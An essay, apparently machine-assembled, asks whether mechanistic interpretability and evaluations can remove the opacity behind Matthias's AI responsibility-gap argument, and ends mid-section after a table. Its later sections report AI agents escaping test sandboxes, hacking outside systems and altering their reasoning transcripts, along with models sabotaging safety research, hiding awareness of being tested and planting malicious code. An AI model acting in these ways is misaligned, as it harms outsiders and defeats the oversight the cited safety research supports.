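# Can interpretability and evaluation remove the opacity behind AI responsibility gaps?

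## The responsibility gap argument and its opacity premise

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems that someone should be responsible, though no person meets the usual conditions for responsibility. Philosophers now use the term most often for harms that artificial intelligence (AI) causes. For example, a self-driving car might hit a cyclist, or a diagnostic program might tell a healthy patient that she has cancer, though neither the maker nor the user appears to have done anything blameworthy. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes the phenomenon as a mismatch between how much responsibility strong intuitions call for and how much leading theories allow anyone to assign. A storm that destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution leaves no gap, because nobody seriously thinks that a person should be responsible for it. Gaps can also arise without machines,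 for instance in companies and committees.

Andreas Matthias brought the term "responsibility gap" into the debate about machines in 2004. John Danaher, a lecturer in Galway, called the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal" (Irish Times, 2023), but researchers were still arguing over it two decades later. Its argument rests largely on the opacity premise, the claim that makers and users of learning machines cannot understand or predict them well enough to be responsible for what they do. AI companies and academic groups now work on two kinds of remedy. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and an evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do, judged from its behaviour. Such work could remove this reason for not holding makers and users responsible if the opacity reflects the current state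 of engineering, but not if it is a permanent limit.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* starts with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals describe what they will do in normal use. An operator who switches a machine on accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine departs from its manual, the manufacturer is responsible. Occasionally nobody is. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute delay on each radio signal, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Society treats the loss as an accident and bears the cost.

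Matthias then lets the vehicle learn. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and chooses its route from these memories. When it falls into a hole now, no command from the operator caused the fall. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision rested on data the vehicle gathered after landing. Matthias tells a similar story about a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great expense. The argument behind the stories runs as follows:

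1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. With ordinary machines someone meets this requirement, because the maker has specified what the machine will do and the operator can rely on the specification.
3. A learning machine acts on what it has learned. Nobody wrote that content down, nobody can read it off the machine, and in some machines it goes on changing during use.
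4. The maker and the operator are therefore "in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour", and they lack sufficient control over it.
5. In many places where such machines are useful, no human can supervise them closely enough to step in.
6. So for a growing class of machine actions there is nobody whom it would be just to hold responsible.

Matthias thinks society will not give these machines up, since simpler ones cannot do the same work. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, restate the argument as a dilemma in which people must either keep learning systems and accept that no one is responsible for them, or keep responsibility and give up the systems. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, although they can differ, because the law sometimes makes a firm pay without finding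 it at fault.

The argument relies on two obstacles to prediction. The content of a trained network is unreadable, and some machines keep learning on the job, by trial and error, from people and surroundings that the maker never sees. Matthias observes that mistakes are then a normal part of how the machine improves, and no longer a sign that somebody built it badly. Interpretability tools address the unreadable content directly, but if a machine is still learning, they can at best describe it as it was when inspected. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that the worry has since spread from learning to the opacity, complexity and unpredictability of AI systems in general.

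### The knowledge condition and the control condition

Matthias's first step is close to the view of most philosophers, who name two conditions for blame. The control condition requires that the person had enough influence over what happened. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what their conduct might lead to. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, his ignorance seems to excuse him. On the usual view, it does not excuse him if it is his own fault, say because he threw away the instruction booklet unread or walked past a warning sign above the button. The words "should have known" matter for AI because a developer who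 skipped an obvious test cannot plead ignorance of what it would have shown.

Philosophers usually keep the two conditions apart, though some count knowledge as part of control, according to the notes to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Matthias draws on this connection in arguing that a maker who cannot tell what a machine will do cannot control it either. The general claim of gap arguments, as Porter (2021) describes it in a doctoral thesis on autonomous systems, is that humans do not sufficiently meet either condition when a harm is unforeseen. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The split is useful here because interpretability and evaluation produce knowledge first, and add to control only where somebody can act on that knowledge.

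### Why a trained network differs from written code

A programmer who writes software by hand chooses every instruction. Matthias describes this programmer as able to inspect the program at any moment, explain it to an observer who can check the explanation, and trace each error to a statement and correct it. This description idealizes large programs, which perhaps no single person fully understands, but someone still wrote each line with an intention.

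Nobody writes the corresponding part of a neural network. The network consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. For three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, the output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃). During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and changes the weights a little to reduce the error. It repeats this until the network performs well. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but usually not the final values of the weights.

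They can read every one of those values but mostly cannot say what the values accomplish. The weights act jointly and nonlinearly, so a reader can learn almost nothing from a single number. Zednik adds that the abstract features a network learns to represent often do not correspond to individual weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly argues that even researchers with full access to the learning mechanism do not understand how a network learns what it does. Publishing the weights would therefore not solve this problem, which is separate from secrecy.

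Developers of current systems describe their position in similar terms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. People set the conditions, but the structure that emerges is hard to explain. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that a model learns in training as inscrutable to its developers. In 2026, Anthropic presented a tool meant to reduce this ignorance, the natural language autoencoder, in which researchers train a model to put its internal activity into words. Nobody knows what a given pattern of activity encodes, so the researchers can't check the wording directly. Instead, they train a second copy of the model to rebuild the original activity from the words alone. The method has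 already helped them find the training data that made an early version of one model answer some English questions in other languages.

### Opaque to whom, and when

Zednik takes his definition of opacity from the philosophy of computer simulation. According to Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, a process is epistemically opaque to a knower X at time t if and only if there is some epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know at t. Humphreys does not specify what counts as "epistemically relevant". Zednik takes the term to cover any step or state that the knower could cite to explain another step or the final output.

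On this definition, opacity depends on the knower and the time. Zednik gives the example of a program that estimates the risk of a loan. A bank teller needs to know what the entries for income and address mean and which output to pass on, while an engineer who wants to improve the program needs to know which internal variables turn the entries into the output. The same program can therefore be clear enough for the teller's work but opaque to the engineer. Opacity can also change over time. Some equations can currently be solved only by step-by-step computation, and Humphreys accepts that if new mathematics supplied exact solutions, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. He uses a separate term, essential opacity, for cases in which the knower's nature makes the knowledge impossible.

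*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adds that whether opacity matters depends on the knower's purpose. A cancer genomics model may be too opaque to explain a biological mechanism, yet researchers may still have the control they need for another goal. Holding someone responsible is also a purpose, and it may require less knowledge than a scientific explanation does.

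Matthias does not limit his claim about opacity to particular people or a particular time. He says neural networks are black boxes because of how they are built: people can test them and watch the output, but cannot look at the information stored inside. That was a fair description of what engineers could do in 2004. To show that the networks are opaque in principle, he would need a further argument that no maker, with any tool, could ever do better. His point about machines that keep learning from their surroundings is harder to tie to the tools of 2004, but it concerns unpredictability rather than opacity.

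### Opacity, unpredictability and lack of control

Opacity, unpredictability and lack of control can each occur without the other two. Most people who own a microwave oven could not explain how it heats soup, but they know what it will do and can switch it off. Nothing is hidden in the mechanism of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, and physicists can write down its equations of motion. But a difference in the starting angle too small to measure soon produces a quite different swing, so nobody can predict where the lower rod will point a minute later, though anyone can stop it with a hand. No one can hold back the tide, even though its causes are well understood and printed tables give its times long in advance.

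The same separation applies to AI systems. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) considers an object-recognition system that flags possible threats to security staff. Its recommendations may be opaque and surprising, but a person decides how to act on them and can prevent a mistake from becoming a tragedy. If the system were authorized to engage targets by itself, beyond the range of its operators' radio link, there might be no one who could halt a mistaken attack. The recognition software could be identical in both cases. Conversely, in Matthias's example of a remotely steered Mars vehicle, delay and bad weather keep the technician from controlling the vehicle even though nothing about it is opaque. An advance in interpretability could therefore remove a system's opacity without making its users better able to stop it.

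### Two levels of foresight

"Predicting what the machine will do" can mean two things. Type-level foresight is knowing that a system will sometimes cause a certain kind of harm, and roughly how often. Case-level foresight is knowing in advance that it will cause a particular harm on a particular occasion. A person can have nearly perfect type-level foresight and almost no case-level foresight. Suppose that each lift ride has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of stranding a passenger, and that one manufacturer's lifts make a million rides a year. The manufacturer should expect about ten stranded passengers a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 99.995 per cent. But the chance for any given ride is only 0.001 per cent, and the manufacturer cannot predict who will be stranded or when.

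Matthias anticipated this reply and dismissed it in a footnote. Even if 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance, he writes, the statistic doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help with responsibility. That amounts to demanding foresight in each case, which is stricter than the philosophical literature on blame. Philosophers disagree about how specific a person's foresight must be, but even the stricter view requires only a belief that the harm might happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think that to be blameworthy for Mary's broken arm, John must have believed that she would or might break an arm, while others think it is enough that he believed someone would or might be hurt.

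One of Matthias's cases is hard to reconcile with his footnote. He describes a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, whose designers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Its limitations are "clearly known beforehand", yet he concludes that the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm. He reasons that the programmer did the best anyone could, and that society chose to use a risky technology for its benefits. This may well be right, but the excuse is based on justified risk, so better tools for understanding the program would not affect it.

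*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, replies to Matthias that foreseeing the type of harm can be enough for responsibility, even if the particular event was not foreseen. Suppose a driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He is responsible because he knew the risk and chose to drive, even though he did not know he would have a seizure on that trip and could not steer once it began. According to the chapter, buyers of self-driving cars are in the same position because the kinds of accident such cars can cause are limited and familiar. The chapter concedes that a responsibility gap may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable.

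The same ambiguity arises in negligence cases, where an injured person must normally show that the harm was foreseeable. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and AI developers to argue that the particular chain of events was too novel to anticipate. The outcome can depend on which description the court accepts.

### What it would take to dissolve the premise

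The question of whether new tools could make the opacity premise false has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, someone would have to be able to work out beforehand what the system would do in any situation it might face, and whether harm would follow. Even one kind of surprise that no method could remove would make this impossible.

The weak reading requires only enough foresight for responsibility. When deciding to build, release or use the system, some identifiable person must have been able to learn what kinds of harm it was liable to cause and roughly how often or under what conditions. That person must also have been able to do something about it, such as restricting the system's use or holding it back. On this reading, a surprise counts against the tools only if careful investigation would not have revealed that kind of harm. Rane (2026) argues that ordinary people should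 not be expected to foresee harmful AI behaviour, because it departs from human behaviour in unexpected ways, and that foreseeability depends largely on the diligence of the creators, who currently have little incentive to be diligent. If so, some of the ignorance behind the opacity premise is no excuse. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), however, reports the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the AI is explainable or transparent.

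Matthias points out that networks are unreadable and that some keep changing, but this is mainly evidence against full foresight. To conclude that nobody is responsible, he must also show that manufacturers cannot even know the odds of harm. Knowing the odds may make a manufacturer responsible for running a risk, or for selling lifts without a proper warning, but Matthias calls this "a different point" from responsibility for the particular harm. Whether the distinction holds depends on whether people who knowingly take a risk are also responsible for the harm that results, a moral question that no discovery about neural networks will settle.

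Writers take four positions on the opacity premise. Some regard opacity as a temporary engineering problem that better tools, or a decision to build more legible systems, could solve. Abungu comes close to this view in holding that opacity results from developers choosing accuracy and efficiency over interpretability. Others expect testing to provide enough type-level foresight even if the model's inner workings remain opaque. A third group holds that full foresight is impossible in principle. A fourth holds that responsibility never required anyone to know the mechanism, so the opacity premise, even if true, does not support Matthias's conclusion. These positions overlap more than their advocates' disputes suggest, since a person can think full foresight impossible and still believe that a developer who tests carefully will know enough to be blamed.

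## The view that opacity is a passing engineering problem

People who regard opacity as temporary can point out that most work on removing it is recent. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find forerunners in the 1960s and 1980s, but they date the modern effort to the years just after deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, first achieved practical success. In 2014, two researchers showed that the early layers of an image-recognition network respond to edges and the deeper ones to more complex patterns. The founding studies of mechanistic interpretability appeared around 2020, and by mid-2024 researchers could extract concepts from models with billions of weights. Matthias's paper predates nearly all of this work.

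Researchers also have better access to a network than any biologist has to a brain. They can record the activity of every neuron at once, switch any of them off, and run the same input again as often as they like. On this view, researchers will learn what the recorded numbers mean as their methods improve.

An incident from July 2026 shows why this view is attractive. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, and that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7 per cent of those the investigators evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's internal activity. Henry writes that it "looked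 unreadable because it went unread", but adds that this was only partly a choice, since existing tools struggle with long episodes of this kind. The incident is therefore only weak evidence that examining the internal activity would have helped.

### Neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another. They alternate with blocks of neurons, called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which work on each position separately. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation, which is how strongly it fires, and adds the result to the residual stream.

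A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something a person could name, such as the state of Texas or a rhyme with "grab it". Researchers could understand a network by cataloguing its neurons if every feature had its own neuron, but early work suggested that features can share neurons. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things.

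The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't give each concept a neuron of its own. Take a network with two neurons and three concepts. It can assign each concept a direction in the plane of the two activations, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

As long as only one concept is present at a time, the later layers can identify it from the pair of activations. But all three concepts change the first neuron's activation, so a researcher who watches only that neuron will see their effects mixed together.

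### Sparse autoencoders

To undo this packing, researchers train a small second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, from a company that specializes in interpretability, describes it as a two-layer network with an added penalty that favours sparsity, meaning that few units are active at once. It works in two steps. An encoder turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths f, usually much longer than x, and sets negative values to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from f:

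f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make the following quantity small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The coefficient λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy.

The example with three concepts shows why the penalty matters. Suppose that the decoder has learned the three directions and that only the first concept is present, so x = d₁. One unit of the first feature rebuilds x exactly. Two units of the first feature plus one unit of each of the others also rebuild x exactly, because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is λ for the first combination and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only the feature for the concept that is present.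 A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

Researchers then label each feature by reading passages of text in which it is strongly active. Barez and colleagues list several of the method's known faults. Some features never activate, and some duplicate others. A second training run from a different random start can also produce a different set of features, so a feature may be partly a product of the method.

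### Circuits and attribution graphs

A list of features is still only a parts list. A circuit is a set of features or neurons, with the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. Their method has five steps:

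1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what the MLP blocks add to the residual stream. Theirs has 30 million features, which take the place of the model's neurons.
2. They run the model on one prompt. They keep its attention patterns as they are, and add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They can do this because the features' contributions simply add up, as *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains. The result is an attribution graph, in which each node is a feature and each line a contribution.
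4. They remove the nodes and lines that hardly matter, and group the remaining features by meaning.
5. They go back to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the graph describes the replacement, not the model itself, so it is only a hypothesis about the model until somebody intervenes on the model.

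### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The model might have first identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

The attribution graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital city. This group and the Texas features together activated features that promote the word "Austin". The other route was a shortcut that bypassed Texas.

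The researchers then tested the two-step route by suppressing one group of features at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They found the features for California by running the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorized link between Dallas and Austin alone would not explain that answer. When the researchers substituted a place that was not a US state, they sometimes had to activate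 its features more strongly.

Other groups have found similar mechanisms with different tools. *ADAG* (2026) automates the labelling of attribution graphs and applies it to the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with public weights. Steering a cluster of components labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with 93.4 per cent probability. Steering the "Dallas Texas" cluster left "Austin" with a probability of only 52.7 per cent, and "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta" were the next most likely answers. But many clusters in the same graph had almost no effect on the answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced and steered how a model answers the same kind of city, state and capital question. They used small sets of ordinary neurons, so they did not need a replacement model.

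The method also works on questions where mistakes would do harm. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain under the ribs, headache and nausea, and asked what else to check for. The model activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt did not name it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's leading suggestion changed to asking about decreased appetite, a sign of the bile duct disorder that was its other candidate diagnosis. An investigator would want this kind of evidence after a harmful misdiagnosis.

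Lindsey and colleagues do not present these cases as typical. They obtained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published a selection of the successes, each of which covers only a small part of what the model did. Interventions can also mislead. The same paper reported that Claude plans its rhymes. Before it began the second line of a couplet, features for the final word "rabbit" were already active, and changing them changed the ending. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reran this experiment on models with public weights. One measure seemed to show planning, but it counted lines that began with the injected word "around" and then ended in "around" or "found". Steering added no genuine changes of rhyme and removed some that the model would have made without it. This result does not refute the finding about Claude, which is a different model, but it shows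 that an intervention can appear to confirm a mechanism that is not there.

### Turning internal activity into text

Attribution graphs take a lot of work. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that they took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words. Researchers have therefore looked for tools that describe a model's internal activity directly in words.

One is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that training rewards only how accurately the model's internal activity can be rebuilt from the descriptions, so it does not directly require them to be true or even readable. In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training, for example by mentioning a user's occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation.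 Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. An auditor who saw only the model's answers could easily have missed these cases. The researchers confirmed the findings with independent methods.

Another is the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which here records how a small change in a layer's activity would affect what comes later. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts. Some positions add mostly noise, so an improved version sorts the activity into clusters and largely discards those that give poor readings. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's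 reasoning more reliably than the original, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

### Cammarata's case that networks are "already clean"

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are worth using only if the neurons themselves are too jumbled to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons can be read directly. The essay is partly a retraction, because Cammarata helped to find some of the early evidence for superposition.

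Its estimates concern Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model with public weights. They treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "neuron poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. Cammarata contrasts this with two results from 2023. In an Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

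The studies used different models, tools and standards for understanding a neuron, so these numbers don't show growth from 1.7 to 90 per cent in three years. Cammarata warns that the share of neurons with one job depends on how far down into weak activations one looks, and on what one counts as "one thing". A neuron that fires strongly for the Titanic also fires weakly for stories about other voyages and for steam engines, so whether it has one job or three is partly a matter of taste. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says that a single score isn't that important, but reports that early reviewers felt lost when the essay left the score out.

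The essay's explanation matters more than the score. Under superposition, a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron because they do not interfere, so a researcher cannot work out from the concepts themselves why they share it. Cammarata thinks that neurons mostly start by detecting one thing and extend to related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, though its history explains the connection. Cammarata also revisits InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After standard improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. If this is right, engineers removed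 much of that model's opacity while trying to do something else, as one would expect if opacity were a passing engineering problem.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues 2026), a more technical companion that Goodfire published in November, studied the neurons of another Qwen model. The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at a time. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations at each step raised the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, by only 2.9 per cent. They then sorted each neuron's effects into distinct roles, and found that most neurons have one role or one that dominates. Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether it predicted the neuron's behaviour. A second model, given only the description, predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire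 in a passage when the alternatives were random text. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description, they reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing it. The second test is probably the better guide to how complete the descriptions are, since a rough description is often enough to rule out random text. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

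### Anthropic's tests of single neurons

Two weeks later, Anthropic published related results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap 2026), which looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were spread over many neurons, so the researchers usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

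Readable neurons are not always the best tool for a practical job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text, and the neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. Finally, they helped to show that most of the "unlearning" methods the researchers tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge without removing it, so a developer who relied on the model's answers might believe the knowledge was gone.

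### Critics of the neuron findings

Several interpretability researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Money is also at stake. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

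Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be true, because a researcher can know the main function of most neurons and still understand very little of what they do together.

The most detailed criticism so far concerns scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep to stay within Goodfire's allowance of a 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if every neuron had a clear label, an explanation of a single token from the largest Gemma model might have to mention hundreds of thousands of them. The post also reports that Goodfire left one always-active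 part of its own model untouched, and that including this part raises the share of neurons kept from about 8 to about 18 per cent. The post does not test the 90 per cent estimate, though a test is planned.

Older evidence about image models supports the same conclusion. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an influential early image network, with principal components, which are the directions along which activity varies most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, also warn that superposition can undermine explanations built on single neurons. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet, like InceptionV1, has an outdated architecture. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it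 on AlexNet.

This dispute matters little to whether opacity is temporary. Researchers may be able to read networks directly, as Cammarata holds, or may need a translation such as a sparse autoencoder, as the critics hold. Either way, people now understand parts of networks that nobody understood in 2004, which is strong evidence that trained networks are not unreadable by nature.

### From legible parts to foreseeable behaviour

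Matthias's argument, however, is about prediction. A reply would have to go roughly like this: researchers can say what the parts of a network do, and the parts produce the network's behaviour, so researchers can foresee that behaviour. This conclusion follows only if descriptions of the parts can be combined to predict how the whole will behave in situations nobody has examined. Understanding the parts does not guarantee this, since a double pendulum's parts are fully understood and its motion is still unpredictable.

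There are at least two reasons to doubt that this follows automatically. One is that small errors can add up. Suppose that a behaviour depends on a chain of 20 neurons, and that each description independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Errors may matter less in real networks, because several routes often lead to the same answer, as they did with Dallas, but researchers have to show this by experiment.

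The other reason is that researchers derive their descriptions from particular texts. An attribution graph holds for a single prompt, and a neuron's label summarizes the passages in which somebody saw it fire. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers took up this work hoping to predict the new and harmful things language models might do in unexpected situations. A description that fits ordinary text may fail in these situations. The swap from Texas to California is encouraging because the researchers predicted the result of a change before making it, but they chose the change themselves, and the question had one right answer.

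Full foresight would also require the method to cover everything a model might do, which is far beyond present tools. Theorists have found that even locating circuits can be computationally hard, and in December Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus away from fully explaining networks. On the weaker reading of the opacity premise, responsibility requires only type-level foresight before release. The audits with natural language autoencoders and with neurons come closest to this, since they uncovered kinds of misbehaviour and not just the cause of one answer. But Shone and Dunlap worked with models that researchers had deliberately given a hidden behaviour, so there was something to find. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model does not yet know how reassuring that result is. To find out, researchers would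 have to use what they read inside a model to predict its failures on new tasks, write the predictions down in advance, and then count the failures they had missed.

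## The view that testing can supply enough foresight

Testers can estimate how often a model will fail without examining its internals. They give it tasks like those it will be used for and record how often it fails. On the weak reading of the opacity premise, this could give makers enough type-level foresight even if nobody fully understood the network's computations.

Testers observe a system's behaviour directly, so they do not have to infer it from neurons or circuits. But they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have difficulty predicting how the system will behave on the rest.

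### What different evaluations can show

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers usually switch off safeguards, such as filters that block hacking, to find the upper limit. A model that has broken into a network can clearly break into networks of that kind, but a failure is weaker evidence, because better tools or more time might have changed the result. OpenAI uses such tests to sort its models into risk levels. A model reaches its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

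A dangerous ability does no harm until it is used, so testers also study a model's tendencies. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the aim of these tests as finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity, and calls them still nascent. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. In a later round, UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively continued in 7 per cent of cases, two other Claude models did so in 3 and 4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Figures like these provide type-level foresight, but they hold only for the scenarios that the testers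 wrote.

In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and search for inputs that make the model fail. One common target is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, and the developer can then try to fix it, but it does not show how often ordinary users will run into that failure. A red team that finds nothing may have missed the inputs that cause failures.

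Automated audits make long and dangerous scenarios easy to run. In Petri, an audit tool that UK AISI uses, a second language model simulates everything the tested model interacts with, including websites and command outputs. UK AISI used it to follow up an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project during a hacking exercise. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used an automated pipeline to write 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise named a permitted target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded whether the model attacked an outsider instead. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

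| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
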